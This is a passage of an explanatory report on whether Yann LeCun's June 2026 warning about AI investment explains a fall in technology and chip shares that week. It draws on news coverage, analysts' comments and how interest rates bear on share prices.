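Technology shares fell on Monday 22 June, the next trading day after CNBC published the interview on Thursday 18 June. American exchanges were closed on Friday for the Juneteenth holiday. CleanTechnica discussed LeCun's warning and the fall in the same article, but did not say that the warning had caused the fall.

The Nasdaq closed 1.3% lower on Monday, and Alphabet and Amazon each lost about 5%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble for a second day*. Reuters attributed the selling to worries about AI spending and also mentioned that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind, was leaving for Anthropic.

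On Tuesday South Korea's main share index fell nearly 10%, and chipmakers led American shares down. The memory-chip maker Micron lost more than 13% and the Nasdaq more than 2%. In ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026), some analysts attributed the falls to profit-taking (selling shares to lock in earlier gains). Others mentioned the cost of AI and the prospect of higher interest rates. Futures prices implied about a 50% chance of a rate rise in September.

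Interest rates matter here because most of the profits investors expect from AI are years away. At a rate of 4%, $100 due in five years is worth about $82 today, and at 6%, about $75. Higher rates can therefore lower the price of AI shares even if investors still expect the same profits.

By Friday, further explanations for the fall in stocks included the rising cost of memory chips and a report that OpenAI might delay its share sale until 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as AI trade faces renewed pressure* (2026). Oracle finished the week down 19%, its worst week in 25 years. The Nasdaq had lost about 4.6% since the day of the interview.

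Veiga's report for the Associated Press and the reports by Reuters and Xinhua do not mention LeCun. Brock Weimer, an analyst at the investment firm Edward Jones, told the AP that there was "no clear catalyst" for Tuesday's fall. The selling had begun before LeCun spoke. SpaceX's shares had been falling since 17 June, and Axios' *Tech stocks tumble again* (2026) described two earlier falls in technology shares, on 5 and 9 June.

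In one article, written on the day of the interview, 卜 did credit LeCun's remarks with renewing the market's doubts about the value of leading AI companies. But 卜 named no investors and cited no share prices, and wrote the article four days before Monday's fall.

The fall is slight evidence for LeCun's view that investors were losing patience. Michigan Public's *Is AI 'one big bubble'?* (2026) said the selling was starting to reflect doubts about whether the AI spending boom was worth it. But a 4.6% loss is less than half of what investors usually call a correction, and Micron's shares were still up 277% for the year on Tuesday afternoon. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, called it "a downdraft, not a crash", though he thought it was fair to question the return on the money going into AI.

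Monday's share falls don't quite match LeCun's argument either. Micron rose 5.8% during the day to a record high, while investors sold shares in the companies paying for the data centres. If investors had expected the labs to run out of money, Micron should have fallen too, because it depends on the same spending. It did fall on Tuesday, but only after the plunge in South Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so investors who doubted either lab could not sell its shares on the stock market.
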